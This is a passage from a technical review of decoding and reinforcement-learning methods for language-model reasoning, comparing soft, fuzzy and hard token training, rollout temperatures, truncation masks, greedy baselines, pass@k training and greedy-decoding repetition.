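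| Fuzzy | 79.6% | 68.5% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 77.9% | 75.9% |
| Soft | 76.8% | 70.7% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 74.8% |

Before training, adding noise to the embeddings lowers the model's score by only 1.2 points in the fuzzy setting, while sampling hard tokens lowers it by 26.4. Fuzzy rollouts therefore seldom contain the mistakes that ruin a chain at temperature 1. Hard rollouts contain many, and training on each failed rollout makes its tokens less likely. Fuzzy training does much less to reduce the probability of bad tokens. The probability left on them does no harm under greedy decoding but still lowers scores under sampling.

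An experiment on the placement of the noise supports this reading. Butt and colleagues added noise to the logits of the five most likely tokens instead of to the embedding, so that it changed the weighting of the tokens directly. Llama 3B trained this way on GSM8K had a gap of only 4.3 points, and its pass@32 fell to 94.0%, almost the same as after hard training on that data (94.1%). The evidence is thin, because this variant had two seeds and improved greedy accuracy by less than two points. Adding noise to all the logits left hard sampled accuracy below that of the untrained model.

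The explanation fits Llama 8B less well. Noise in the fuzzy setting lowers the untrained model's GSM8K score by 13.3 points, and it still lowers the score by 9.9 points after fuzzy training. Training with noise therefore does not always teach a model to tolerate it.

Matching the test decoder to the training method did not help either. The fuzzy-trained Llama 3B scored 78.1% with the noisy decoder it trained with and 79.6% with ordinary greedy decoding. The soft-trained model scored 74.8% with its training decoder and 76.8% with greedy decoding. Butt and colleagues conclude that hard decoding generally works best after all three kinds of training, so developers can train with soft tokens and still deploy the model with standard software.

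### What happens to entropy

Butt and colleagues also measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position. In the untrained Llama models, entropy stays low along greedy chains but climbs steeply along chains sampled at temperature 1. Sampling an unlikely token seems to spread out the probabilities for the tokens that follow, which makes another unlikely token more probable. The earlier estimate for Llama, a constant 0.3% chance of a fatal slip per token, therefore probably overstates the risk early in the chain and understates it later.

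There is no such increase for Qwen, or for the Llama models when they generate soft or fuzzy tokens. This is consistent with the finding that embedding noise harms Llama 3B only slightly, but not with the finding that it greatly harms Llama 8B.

After hard training, entropy along sampled chains drops to about the level of the untrained model's greedy chains. Sampling then produces text much like greedy decoding, and the two scores converge. After soft or fuzzy training, the entropy profiles of sampled and greedy chains both stay close to those of the untrained model. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of variety in larger reasoning models. After training, entropy in the final layer is sharply lower, and sampling at a higher temperature no longer increases the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts.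 Entropy in the middle layers stays relatively high, so some variety may remain in the network.

Butt and colleagues suggest that hard training makes models overconfident. The drop in entropy alone would not prove this, because a model that has learned to solve more problems should be more certain. Results outside mathematics are better evidence. On the science benchmark ARC, hard training on MATH lowered the average probability that Llama 3B gave to each token of the correct answer from about 5.7% to 4.1%, although its accuracy rose slightly, from 72.8% to 73.5%. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this damage. Fuzzy training left the probability at about 5.6%. Soft training sometimes did more harm, lowering Qwen's probabilities on ARC nearly as much as hard training did.

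### A small gap in a damaged model

A closed gap is not enough to call a model's reasoning robust, as one run by Butt and colleagues shows. They trained Llama 8B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and tested it on the harder MATH-500.

| Training on GSM8K | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 31.1% | 79.8% |
| Hard | 20.2% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
| Fuzzy | 44.6% | 33.8% | 83.1% |
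| Soft | 44.7% | 34.8% | 83.9% |

Hard training cut greedy accuracy by more than half but reduced the gap from 13.3 points to 0.4. On OlympiadBench, greedy accuracy fell from 19.6% to 3.8%. Accuracy on GSM8K itself fell only from 82.6% to 81.2%, so the greedy validation scores used to choose the checkpoint could not reveal the problem.

Fuzzy and soft training raised greedy accuracy on MATH by 0.2 and 0.3 points, far less than the variation between seeds, which is above 2 points. Sampled accuracy and pass@32 rose by about 3 to 4 points, but greedy accuracy on OlympiadBench fell by almost 2. Butt and colleagues say that these methods improved the model on MATH, but it is more accurate to say that they preserved an ability that hard training destroyed.

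The cause of the collapse is unclear. The 128-token limit in GSM8K training may have led the model to write chains too short for harder problems. But fuzzy and soft training had the same limit, so it cannot be the whole cause. Llama 3B also got worse after hard training on GSM8K, but much less, falling from 38.0% to 34.6% on MATH-500. After hard training on MATH, with the longer limit, Llama 3B improved on all three benchmarks.

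### The misleading Qwen baseline

The untrained Qwen model scored 8.9% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 17.2% with sampling. This reversal of the usual pattern is an artefact of the prompt format. The scoring program expects one solution that ends with a fixed phrase, but Qwen often solved the problem, left out the phrase, and went on to invent and answer another question. In one example, it correctly calculated that a girl had sold 72 clips and then began a problem about odd functions.

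The model could do the mathematics, since its pass@32 was 95.1%. After hard training on MATH, it followed the format and scored 84.0% with greedy decoding and 83.0% with sampling. Most of the 75-point rise in greedy accuracy must come from learning how to end an answer, so we can learn little about reasoning from either the rise or the initial negative gap.

### Soft decoding after ordinary training

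The opposite mismatch is to train a model on discrete tokens and then let it reason with soft ones. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed this as a way to improve existing models without further training. Its decoder feeds the network a mixture of the most likely tokens until the chain ends, then writes the final answer in ordinary tokens.

They justify the method with an approximation. The probability of an answer y to a problem x is an average over the possible next tokens t:

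p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) p(y | x, t).

The soft decoder makes one prediction from the average of the token embeddings, instead of averaging the predictions that follow each token. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the model reaches the right answer with probability 0.9 after one and 0.3 after the other. The exact average is 0.6. If the network's output were a linear function of its input, the mixed embedding would also give 0.6, and one soft chain could replace a huge number of discrete chains. Real networks are not linear, so the mixed embedding may give a probability close to 0.9, close to 0.3, or something else.

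Zhang and colleagues reported gains for three models with 32 or 70 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, averaged 86.3% on four mathematics and science benchmarks, up from 83.8% with ordinary sampling. The other two models gained 1.7 and 1.1 points. Correct solutions also became up to 22.4% shorter.

The choice of settings weakens the result. The baseline is an average over 16 samples per problem, while the soft scores come from the best of up to 16 combinations of two stopping parameters. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, QwQ's soft score was 83.3% (25 problems), against a baseline of 76.9% (about 23). Picking the best of several settings could produce a two-problem lead by chance.

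QwQ's gains on AIME 2024 and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench depended on the stopping rule, called Cold Stop, which ends the chain once entropy has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps. Without this rule, a network that was not trained on mixed embeddings may start to repeat itself. QwQ scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 57.0% on LiveCodeBench without Cold Stop, both below ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues report no run that combines Cold Stop with ordinary sampling, which would show whether soft tokens contributed anything.

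### Why soft decoding resembles greedy decoding

*LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft decoding on three 32-billion-parameter models, using Zhang and colleagues' software. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Greedy | Sampled | Soft | Soft with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 71.5% | 79.6% |
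| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 84.6% |

Plain soft decoding did worse than sampling for every model. Wu and colleagues describe soft decoding without Cold Stop, and its absence probably explains much of their disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. Their soft decoding score for QwQ on LiveCodeBench was 57.7%, close to the 57.0% that Zhang and colleagues found without Cold Stop.

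Wu and colleagues argue that the network's predictions depend only on the most likely token in each mixture. To test this, they collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ and compared its next predictions after the full mixture, the most likely token alone, and the second most likely token alone. The predictions after the mixture were almost identical to those after the most likely token and often completely different from those after the second most likely token.

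They also looked inside the network at steps where the two leading tokens pointed to different continuations. They gave the two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and translated each layer's state into likely words. Both continuations were present in the first two or three layers. In later layers, the continuation of the 0.6 token became dominant and the other faded. In the earlier example, such a network would return something close to the leading token's prediction, whether that is 0.9 or 0.3, instead of the average of 0.6.

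If the leading token in each mixture determines the next prediction, soft decoding should produce the same chain as greedy decoding. The leading tokens of QwQ's soft chains overlapped with its greedy chains much more than its sampled chains did, though the overlap shrank as the chains grew longer. The accuracies are consistent with a partial collapse into greedy decoding. Soft and greedy scores are nearly equal for DeepSeek's model, but the soft score is 2.6 points lower for QwQ and 2.4 points higher for Skywork.

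Wu and colleagues restored randomness with Gumbel noise, a type of random number. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and picking the highest total selects each token with exactly its original probability. Their decoder instead applies a softmax to the totals, with its own temperature. Suppose again that tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that their noise values are 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3. At a Gumbel temperature of 0.5, the mixture contains 19% of A, 80% of B and 1% of C. B leads this time because of the noise, but A would lead in most other draws.

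With this noise, all three models scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than with ordinary sampling. DeepSeek's model and Skywork improved much more over plain soft decoding, by 8.1 and 5.4 points, so randomness accounts for most of their recovery and softness for little or none.

Others found no reliable benefit from soft decoding. Butt and colleagues saw none in their hard-trained models. Zheng and colleagues applied the Gumbel method to three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters without further training, and average scores were 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than with ordinary sampling. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (He, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested plain soft decoding on four benchmarks in seven languages, averaging 5 or 10 runs for each. Qwen3-4B's accuracy changed by less than 0.8 points on every benchmark, and Qwen3-8B's average went from 63.28% to 63.33%.

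### Training and testing with soft tokens

If soft decoding fails because models have never trained with mixed inputs, training with them might help. Zheng and colleagues propose SofT-GRPO, which uses soft tokens with Gumbel noise in both training and testing. They argue that the Gaussian noise used by Butt and colleagues makes it unclear which change in the token probabilities led to a good answer. A network may have 150,000 tokens but only 1,536 embedding dimensions, so many different changes in the probabilities would move the mixture in the same direction. Gumbel noise avoids this ambiguity because it acts on each token's log-probability separately.

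These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Discrete training, discrete test | Discrete training, soft test | SofT-GRPO, soft test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average accuracy | 61.3% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Same model, pass@32 | 82.4% | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, average accuracy | 32.6% | 32.6% | 32.8% |
| Same model, pass@32 | 55.3% | 57.3% | 57.1% |
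| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy | 73.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Same model, pass@32 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

With SofT-GRPO, average accuracy is practically the same as with discrete tokens, but pass@32 is about 2 points higher. Part of that advantage could come from the test settings, since Zheng and colleagues ran SofT-GRPO at a model temperature of 1 and the other methods at 0.6. They report that the advantage also holds at other temperatures.

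SofT-GRPO's soft tokens are nearly discrete because it uses a Gumbel temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, the example mixture above would be 99.9% token B. Even when two tokens are equally likely, one gets more than 99% of the weight in about 77% of draws, compared with 18% at a Gumbel temperature of 0.5. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the Gumbel temperature to 0.25 or removed the top-p truncation. The method therefore works in a range where soft tokens differ little from sampled hard ones, which may be why the average accuracies are so close.

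Zheng and colleagues also claim that SofT-GRPO clearly improves on the soft training of Butt and colleagues. For Llama 3B, they report 77.6% against 75.5% on GSM8K and 47.2% against 41.3% on MATH-500. The scores for Butt and colleagues' model come from noisy soft decoding, which was not the best decoder for that model. With hard greedy decoding, it reached 77.9% on GSM8K and 44.7% on MATH-500, so SofT-GRPO's advantage disappears on GSM8K and shrinks by more than half on MATH-500. Zheng and colleagues do not report how SofT-GRPO's models perform with discrete decoding.

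A later method takes the trade-off between accuracy and variety further. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, let the model reason with vectors that need not be mixtures of its token embeddings. For Llama 3B, pass@32 rose to 60.7%, from 57.1% with SofT-GRPO, but average accuracy fell from 32.8% to 26.6%, less than a point above the untrained model with discrete sampling. A user might therefore prefer this model if they can check 32 answers, but not if they need only one.

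### Soft tokens in imitation learning

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) adds soft tokens to imitation training. The method first runs the model over the expert's solution and records its predicted probabilities at every position. It then replaces each input token with a blend of the expert's token and the model's soft prediction for that position. The proportions are random, and the blend is usually either nearly all expert token or nearly all prediction. The model still has to predict the expert's next token, so it is trained to continue from inputs that reflect its own uncertainty.

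Across seven Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, this method raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K by 2.1 to 4.1 points over ordinary imitation. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings helped much less, by at most 0.9 points for Gemma2-2B, so the method's gain evidently comes partly from the model's own predictions.

Fahes and colleagues then compared decoders on Gemma2-2B, including "half soft", which blends the greedy token and the soft token equally at every step.

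| Decoder on GSM8K | After ordinary imitation | After Soft Teacher Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| Half soft | 44.0% | 46.5% |
| Fully soft | 41.6% | 43.3% |

Discrete decoding again worked best after training with soft tokens. Fully soft decoding lowered the score by 5.2 points after Soft Teacher Forcing and by 3.1 after ordinary imitation, so training on soft inputs did not make the model better suited to soft decoding. This may be because the mixtures in training always followed the expert's text, whereas in soft decoding each mixture depends on the model's earlier ones, so errors can build up. A fourth decoder, which used a mixture for one step and then switched to greedy decoding, scored 48.7%, too close to 48.5% to count as an improvement.

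Fahes and colleagues did not test sampling, so their results do not show whether the method changes the gap between greedy and sampled decoding. They also studied only mathematics and models of at most 9 billion parameters, and they trained small added matrices instead of all the weights.

### What short chains and small models leave untested

In the experiments of Butt and colleagues, sampling is the weaker decoder, and training on sampled chains removes its errors. Models that write long chains can instead do worse under greedy decoding. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* found the large greedy deficit of DeepSeek-R1-Distill in tests after reinforcement learning, in which the model could write up to 32,768 tokens. The model's scores also varied much more between training seeds under greedy decoding, with a spread of 2.7 to 9.6 points,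 compared with 0.4 to 1.0 under sampling. Qwen2.5-Math, whose greedy and sampled scores nearly agree, had a limit of 2,688 tokens. Reinforcement learning on sampled chains therefore does not close the gap for every model. It can correct errors that occur in the rollouts, but it may never correct endless repetition that occurs mainly under greedy decoding.

A limit of 512 tokens leaves little room for such repetition, and because a final answer is forced, the model can still succeed even if its chain has stalled. The results of Butt and colleagues therefore cannot show whether fuzzy training, which stays close to the greedy chain, would make repetition more or less common in long reasoning. SofT-GRPO's experiments include long-chain models, but no tests of them with greedy decoding.

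Butt and colleagues tested hard tokens only at temperatures 0 and 1, and they note that the best temperature for a single answer may lie in between. The scores at temperature 0.6 from Zheng and colleagues suggest that much of the gap after soft and fuzzy training might also disappear when answers are sampled at a temperature below 1. If so, a developer could keep the higher pass@32 of these models without losing much accuracy on a single sampled answer.

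## Choosing the training sampler with the test decoder in mind

A developer who plans to test a model with a particular decoder could use the same decoder for the rollouts. Developers usually sample rollouts at temperature 1 and test at a lower temperature instead, partly because any other rollout temperature complicates the training update.

### Each temperature is a different policy

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, write the probability of token a at temperature T as

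π_T(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T),

where z_a is the token's logit and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The same weights therefore give a different policy at every temperature. Training is "off-policy" when the rollouts come from a policy other than the one that the update assumes.

Suppose the rollouts are sampled at T = 0.6, but the software computes the update as though T were 1. Take the earlier example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and assume that all three lead to correct answers, so the model has nothing to learn. At T = 0.6, A makes up 73% of the samples. If the model fits its samples fully at T = 1, A's probability rises to 73%. The next round starts from this higher probability, so A reaches 87% after two rounds and 96% after three. With rollouts at T = 1.2, A instead falls to 56%, 52% and 49% over three rounds, and the distribution keeps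 flattening.

Zhao and colleagues found that training failed when the sampling temperature was too low or too high. To make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reason more briefly, they sampled eight answers per problem, kept the correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens, and trained the model to imitate them. At temperature 1, this cut the average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%. At 0.3 and 0.6, answers became far too short and accuracy fell or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss rose steadily and never converged. That loss is the negative log-probability of the sampled answers, so it should rise if each round leaves the model less certain.

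Zhao and colleagues conclude that the rollout temperature should be 1.0. Their runs support this only when the update assumes T = 1, as it did in every run. They did not try rollouts at 0.6 with an update at 0.6. Their rollouts also used top-p truncation at 0.95, so even the successful runs were slightly off-policy.

Training a model to imitate only good answers makes it especially prone to this drift. Methods such as GRPO subtract the group's mean reward, so when all the answers are correct, each has an advantage of zero and the drift in the example disappears. When rewards differ, the mismatch still distorts the updates, because each token counts in proportion to how often sampling at the wrong temperature produced it.

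### Matching or correcting the update

The simplest remedy is to compute the update at the rollout temperature. The open-source training library verl does this by default, according to *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026). Training with both the rollouts and the update at 0.6 maximises accuracy under sampling at 0.6, which would suit a test at that temperature.

Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, directly tested whether it helps to match the temperatures used in the update to those used for sampling. Their rollouts used different temperatures for different tokens. One version of the update used those same temperatures, and the other used a fixed base temperature. The matched version trained more stably, especially early on, and gave better and longer answers. This is cleaner evidence than Zhao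 and colleagues' runs at different temperatures, because only the update changed.

Alternatively, the update can stay at T = 1 and weight each sampled token by an importance ratio, its probability at T = 1 divided by its probability under the sampler. In the example with rollouts at 0.6, the weights are 0.82 for A, 1.30 for B and 2.7 for C. C appears in only 3.7% of samples, but its weight restores its 10% share on average.

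The weights become extreme at low temperatures. At T = 0.3, C would need a weight of 43. In one experiment, *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* caps weights at 5, which keeps rare tokens from dominating an update but leaves them underrepresented. The problem is worse for long chains, because a chain's weight is the product of its token weights. Even at T = 0.6, the average squared weight is 1.15 for one token like the example's and about 17 for a run of 20, compared with 1 when the policies match. *Let it Calm* (2025) concludes more generally that temperatures far from 1 can make the estimated update very noisy, and it also caps weights.

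An importance ratio helps only if it includes the temperature. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) samples rollouts from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, but its rollout and training software both record probabilities without temperature scaling. If the weights have not changed, the ratio of these probabilities is 1 for every token, whatever the sampling temperature.

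### Common settings and the reasons for them

*EchoRL* (2026), a method for learning from problems that a model already solves every time, samples training rollouts at temperature 1.0 and tests at 0.6. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) uses the same temperatures. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the temperature at 1.0 in both training and testing but truncates more heavily in testing.

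| Study | Rollouts | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| *EchoRL* | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.6 |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 50 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 |
| Li and colleagues | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 1.5B base model | Several temperatures, mostly 1.0 and above | 0.2 for average accuracy, 0.6 for pass@256 |

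The reasons are mostly practical. Zhao and colleagues follow the DeepSeek developers' recommended test settings. Zhuang and colleagues test at temperature 0.2 to bring out the full ability of a base model and at 0.6 to get more varied solutions. They also argue that temperature in training exposes the model to more reasoning paths, including wrong ones that are useful to learn from, whereas in testing it only reshapes fixed probabilities.

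Li and colleagues chose top-p 0.7 "to reduce evaluation variance", but this setting also makes decoding partly greedy. Whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 70%, top-p sampling keeps only that token. Drawing more answers per problem would reduce the variance without changing what the test measures. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard error due to sampling is about 3.2 points with 8 answers per problem and 1.6 points with 32.

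Lowering the temperature at test time after training at temperature 1 seems fairly safe for models that have become confident. In the earlier comparison, Llama 3B trained on ordinary sampled tokens scored the same on GSM8K at temperatures 0.6 and 1.

### Varying the rollout temperature

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, trained Qwen3 base models on MATH with GRPO at three fixed temperatures and with three samplers that change the temperature. One of these samplers, annealed decoding from *Let it Calm*, starts each answer at 1.2 and cools towards 0.1. Another, TAMPO from *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), adapts the temperature between 0.6 and 1.5 during training.

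The third is the paper's own method, IntroLLM, which adds a small network that takes the model's internal state as input before each token. The network either keeps the current temperature or draws a new one from a learned distribution. Training alternates between this network and the language model, using the same reward for both. It computes token probabilities at the temperatures used in the rollouts.

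The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and average pass@8 over three of them.

| Rollout temperature | 1.7B, accuracy | 1.7B, pass@8 | 4B, accuracy | 4B, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Annealed, 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| TAMPO, 0.6 to 1.5 | 28.3% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
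| IntroLLM | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

Among the fixed temperatures, 1.2 gave the best accuracy for both models, but accuracy varied by only 2 points across them. None caused a collapse like the one Zhao and colleagues saw at 0.6. Annealing did no better than a constant 1.2, and TAMPO did slightly worse. IntroLLM's accuracy was only 1.1 and 1.3 points higher than with a constant 1.2. Its pass@8 lead for the 4B model was larger, at 5.3 points, but depends heavily on three extra problems out of 30 on AIME and two out of 40 on another competition set.

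When a network learns to set the sampling temperature, training also optimises the sampler. If a tester replaces that network with greedy decoding or a fixed temperature, the model runs under a decoding rule it was not trained with.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* shows that the log-probability of any given chain is strictly concave in 1/T. Apart from edge cases, each chain therefore has one temperature at which the model is most likely to write it, which helps explain why different temperatures uncover different solutions. If each step offers A, B and C with the probabilities above, a chain of four As and one B is most likely at about T = 0.43, and a chain of three As, one B and one C at about T = 1.45. The greedy chain is an edge case because its probability keeps rising as T approaches 0.

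Zhuang and colleagues mixed temperatures within each group of rollouts so that developers don't have to find the best one in advance. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and found that single temperatures worked well only below 1.4. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 kept up with the fastest single temperature and overtook it at step 95.

Training with samples drawn at temperature 1.0 and at four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1 matched the best result from 1.0 alone. When the four higher temperatures were between 2.8 and 3.1, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.51. The high temperatures may do so little harm because each answer is compared with others in its group. Text sampled at temperature 3 is almost always wrong, so it lowers the group's mean reward and gives the correct answers sampled at 1.0 a larger advantage.

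Their other method raises the temperature only for tokens where entropy is high compared with recent tokens. The table compares it with constant temperatures on two years of the AIME.

| Training | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, average | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 44.4% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 18.0% | 54.8% | 9.9% | 51.7% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 17.5% | 57.4% | 10.6% | 53.3% |
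| Higher at uncertain tokens | 23.5% | 55.4% | 11.5% | 40.5% |

Average accuracy improved, but pass@256 on AIME 2025 fell below that of the untrained model. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the fall to stronger exploration, which spreads probability over more solution paths. That should raise pass@256, so it seems more likely that the trained model's solutions became less varied. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the token-level method kept pace for about 100 steps and then declined sharply. Mixing temperatures across tokens fixed the decline.

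They also raised the temperature during training. Adding 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a smooth increase, while adding 0.05 every 25 steps hurt accuracy. All three schedules could have the same average rate of increase, and the one that hurt accuracy is between the other two in smoothness, so I suspect its worse result came from chance variation between runs.

 The two stepped schedules certainly do, since both add 0.1 per 50 steps.

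### Greedy rollouts from perturbed models

Greedy rollouts would match a greedy test exactly, but they lack the variety that training needs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried to get variety by changing the weights instead. Their main method, C3PO, adds learned random noise to the weights to create four slightly different copies of the model. Each copy samples four answers at temperature 1, and the update is computed by comparing all 16.

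Adding noise to the weights can change which token is most probable, whereas changing the temperature always keeps tokens in the same order of probability. With Olmo 3 7B, C3PO averaged 44.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.0% for ordinary GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 46.9% and 45.4%. A method that instead raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 when entropy fell averaged 41.5% on Olmo and 45.8% on Qwen, and it produced more malformed rollouts than GRPO.

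In the extreme version of C3PO, a fresh copy of the model generates each of the 16 answers with greedy decoding. The reward swung wildly, and even the most stable run did markedly worse than C3PO with ordinary sampling.

The off-policy problem may be part of the reason. A greedy decoder produces its chain with probability 1, while the same model at temperature 1 may give that chain a probability of one in many thousands. C3PO normally discards rollouts whose importance ratio falls outside 0.5 to 2, and training stalled without such a correction. If the ratio were computed exactly, nearly every long greedy rollout would be discarded, but computing it without accounting for the decoder would hide the mismatch. Fuzzy training also stays close to the greedy chain, but it avoids this problem because its noise gives every step a known probability density.

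Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0.6, so the failure does not show whether greedy rollouts would improve results under greedy decoding if training were stable.

### Truncated rollouts

Truncation creates a mismatch between sampling and the update even at temperature 1. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. Top-p truncation at 0.95 removes C and rescales the others to 72.9% and 27.1%. If the update uses the original probabilities for all three tokens, the importance ratio is 0.96 for either A or B. One such step is harmless, but 17 of them bring the ratio for the whole chain below 0.5.

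The remedy is to store the set of permitted tokens, called a mask, for every step of the rollout. The update then sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) calls this keeping the sampling mask. Recomputing the set from the new weights could exclude a token that appears in the rollout, giving it a probability of zero.

Token masking in reinforcement learning for language predates reasoning models. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced NLPO, which restricts the policy to a top-p set of tokens. A separate copy of the model, refreshed only once every fixed number of updates, determines the set.

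Masked training suits a greedy test, or one with similar truncation, better than a test with unrestricted sampling. The update depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, the tokens inside the mask, so it does not directly change the logit of C, which is outside it. C may keep its 4% probability, and a test at temperature 1 without truncation could then sample it.

### Using the greedy answer as a baseline

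Rennie and colleagues (2017) brought the test decoder into the reward calculation in *Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Their method samples a caption, generates a second one with greedy decoding, and uses the difference in reward as the advantage:

advantage = reward of sampled answer − reward of greedy answer.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct sample gets +1 if the greedy answer is wrong, and a wrong sample gets −1 if the greedy answer is correct. When both are correct or both are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair.

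This looks like training for greedy accuracy, but on average it is training for sampled accuracy. The greedy reward, b, is the same whichever answer y the sampler draws, so its average contribution to the update is

b Σ_y π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b ∇ Σ_y π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting b changes only how noisy the update is. Greedy accuracy itself offers no useful gradient, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the greedy answer as it was.

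Training on samples can still fix a failure under greedy decoding. In the earlier example, three right openings each had a probability of 23.3% and a wrong one had 30%. If training raises the probabilities of the right openings equally, each becomes more likely than the wrong one once sampled accuracy passes 75%, and greedy accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%.

*ReMax* (2023) applies the same baseline to large language models. It needs only one extra answer per problem and no separate network to predict rewards, but its updates are noisier than they would be with a good estimate of the mean reward as the baseline. If sampled accuracy is 70% and the greedy answer is wrong, the average squared advantage is 0.70, compared with 0.21 when the baseline is the true mean. GRPO's baseline is closer to that mean, but GRPO must generate a group of answers for each problem.

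### Training for pass@k

Pass@k is the relevant score for users who can draw several answers and check them, for example by running code against tests. Zhuang and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues (2025) that builds pass@k into the reward and encourages exploration without lowering the quality of solutions.

The formula for pass@k shows where such training directs its effort. If p is the chance that one answer is right, the gradient of 1 − (1 − p)^k is

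k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p.

Ordinary training for sampled accuracy uses ∇p alone. Pass@k training with k = 8 multiplies this gradient by 5.6 for a problem with p = 5%, but by only 0.06 for one with p = 50%. It therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and does little to make a half-reliable solution dependable. Raising p from 50% to 90% would barely change pass@8, which is already 99.6%, but a user who draws one answer would benefit greatly. Pass@k training has no direct benefit for a greedy user either, since k greedy answers to the same problem are normally identical.

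## Why greedy decoding makes reasoning models repeat themselves

A greedy test allows one answer per problem, so a model that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit usually fails that problem. Endless repetition caused DeepSeek-R1-Distill's low greedy scores, and several developers advise users of their reasoning models to sample instead. Earlier language models had the same fault, and researchers had partly explained it before reasoning models existed.

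### Repetition in earlier language models

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding produced loops in 73.7% of texts, and sampling at temperature 1 produced them in 0.2%, about the same as the 0.3% for human writing.

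Tokens in the greedy texts had a geometric mean probability of about 67%, compared with 8% for tokens in human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep using words that are hard to predict. They also found that nearly every phrase they tried became more probable each time it appeared.

They expected less trouble in tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, but that answer does not determine the wording of a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. Long reasoning is therefore closer to open-ended writing in this respect.

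*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) attributes the excessive probability of repetitive text to imitation training itself. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that greedy decoding can run forever even when sampled text always ends. A language model ends a text by producing a special end token. Suppose this token has a probability of 1% at every step and some other token always has more. A sampled text then ends after 100 tokens on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of exceeding 1,000 tokens, while greedy decoding never ends because it never picks the end token.

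The proof uses a small network in which the end token is always the least likely token, but its probability never falls below a minimum. Top-k and top-p truncation can also fail to end the output on such a network, because they can exclude the end token at every step.

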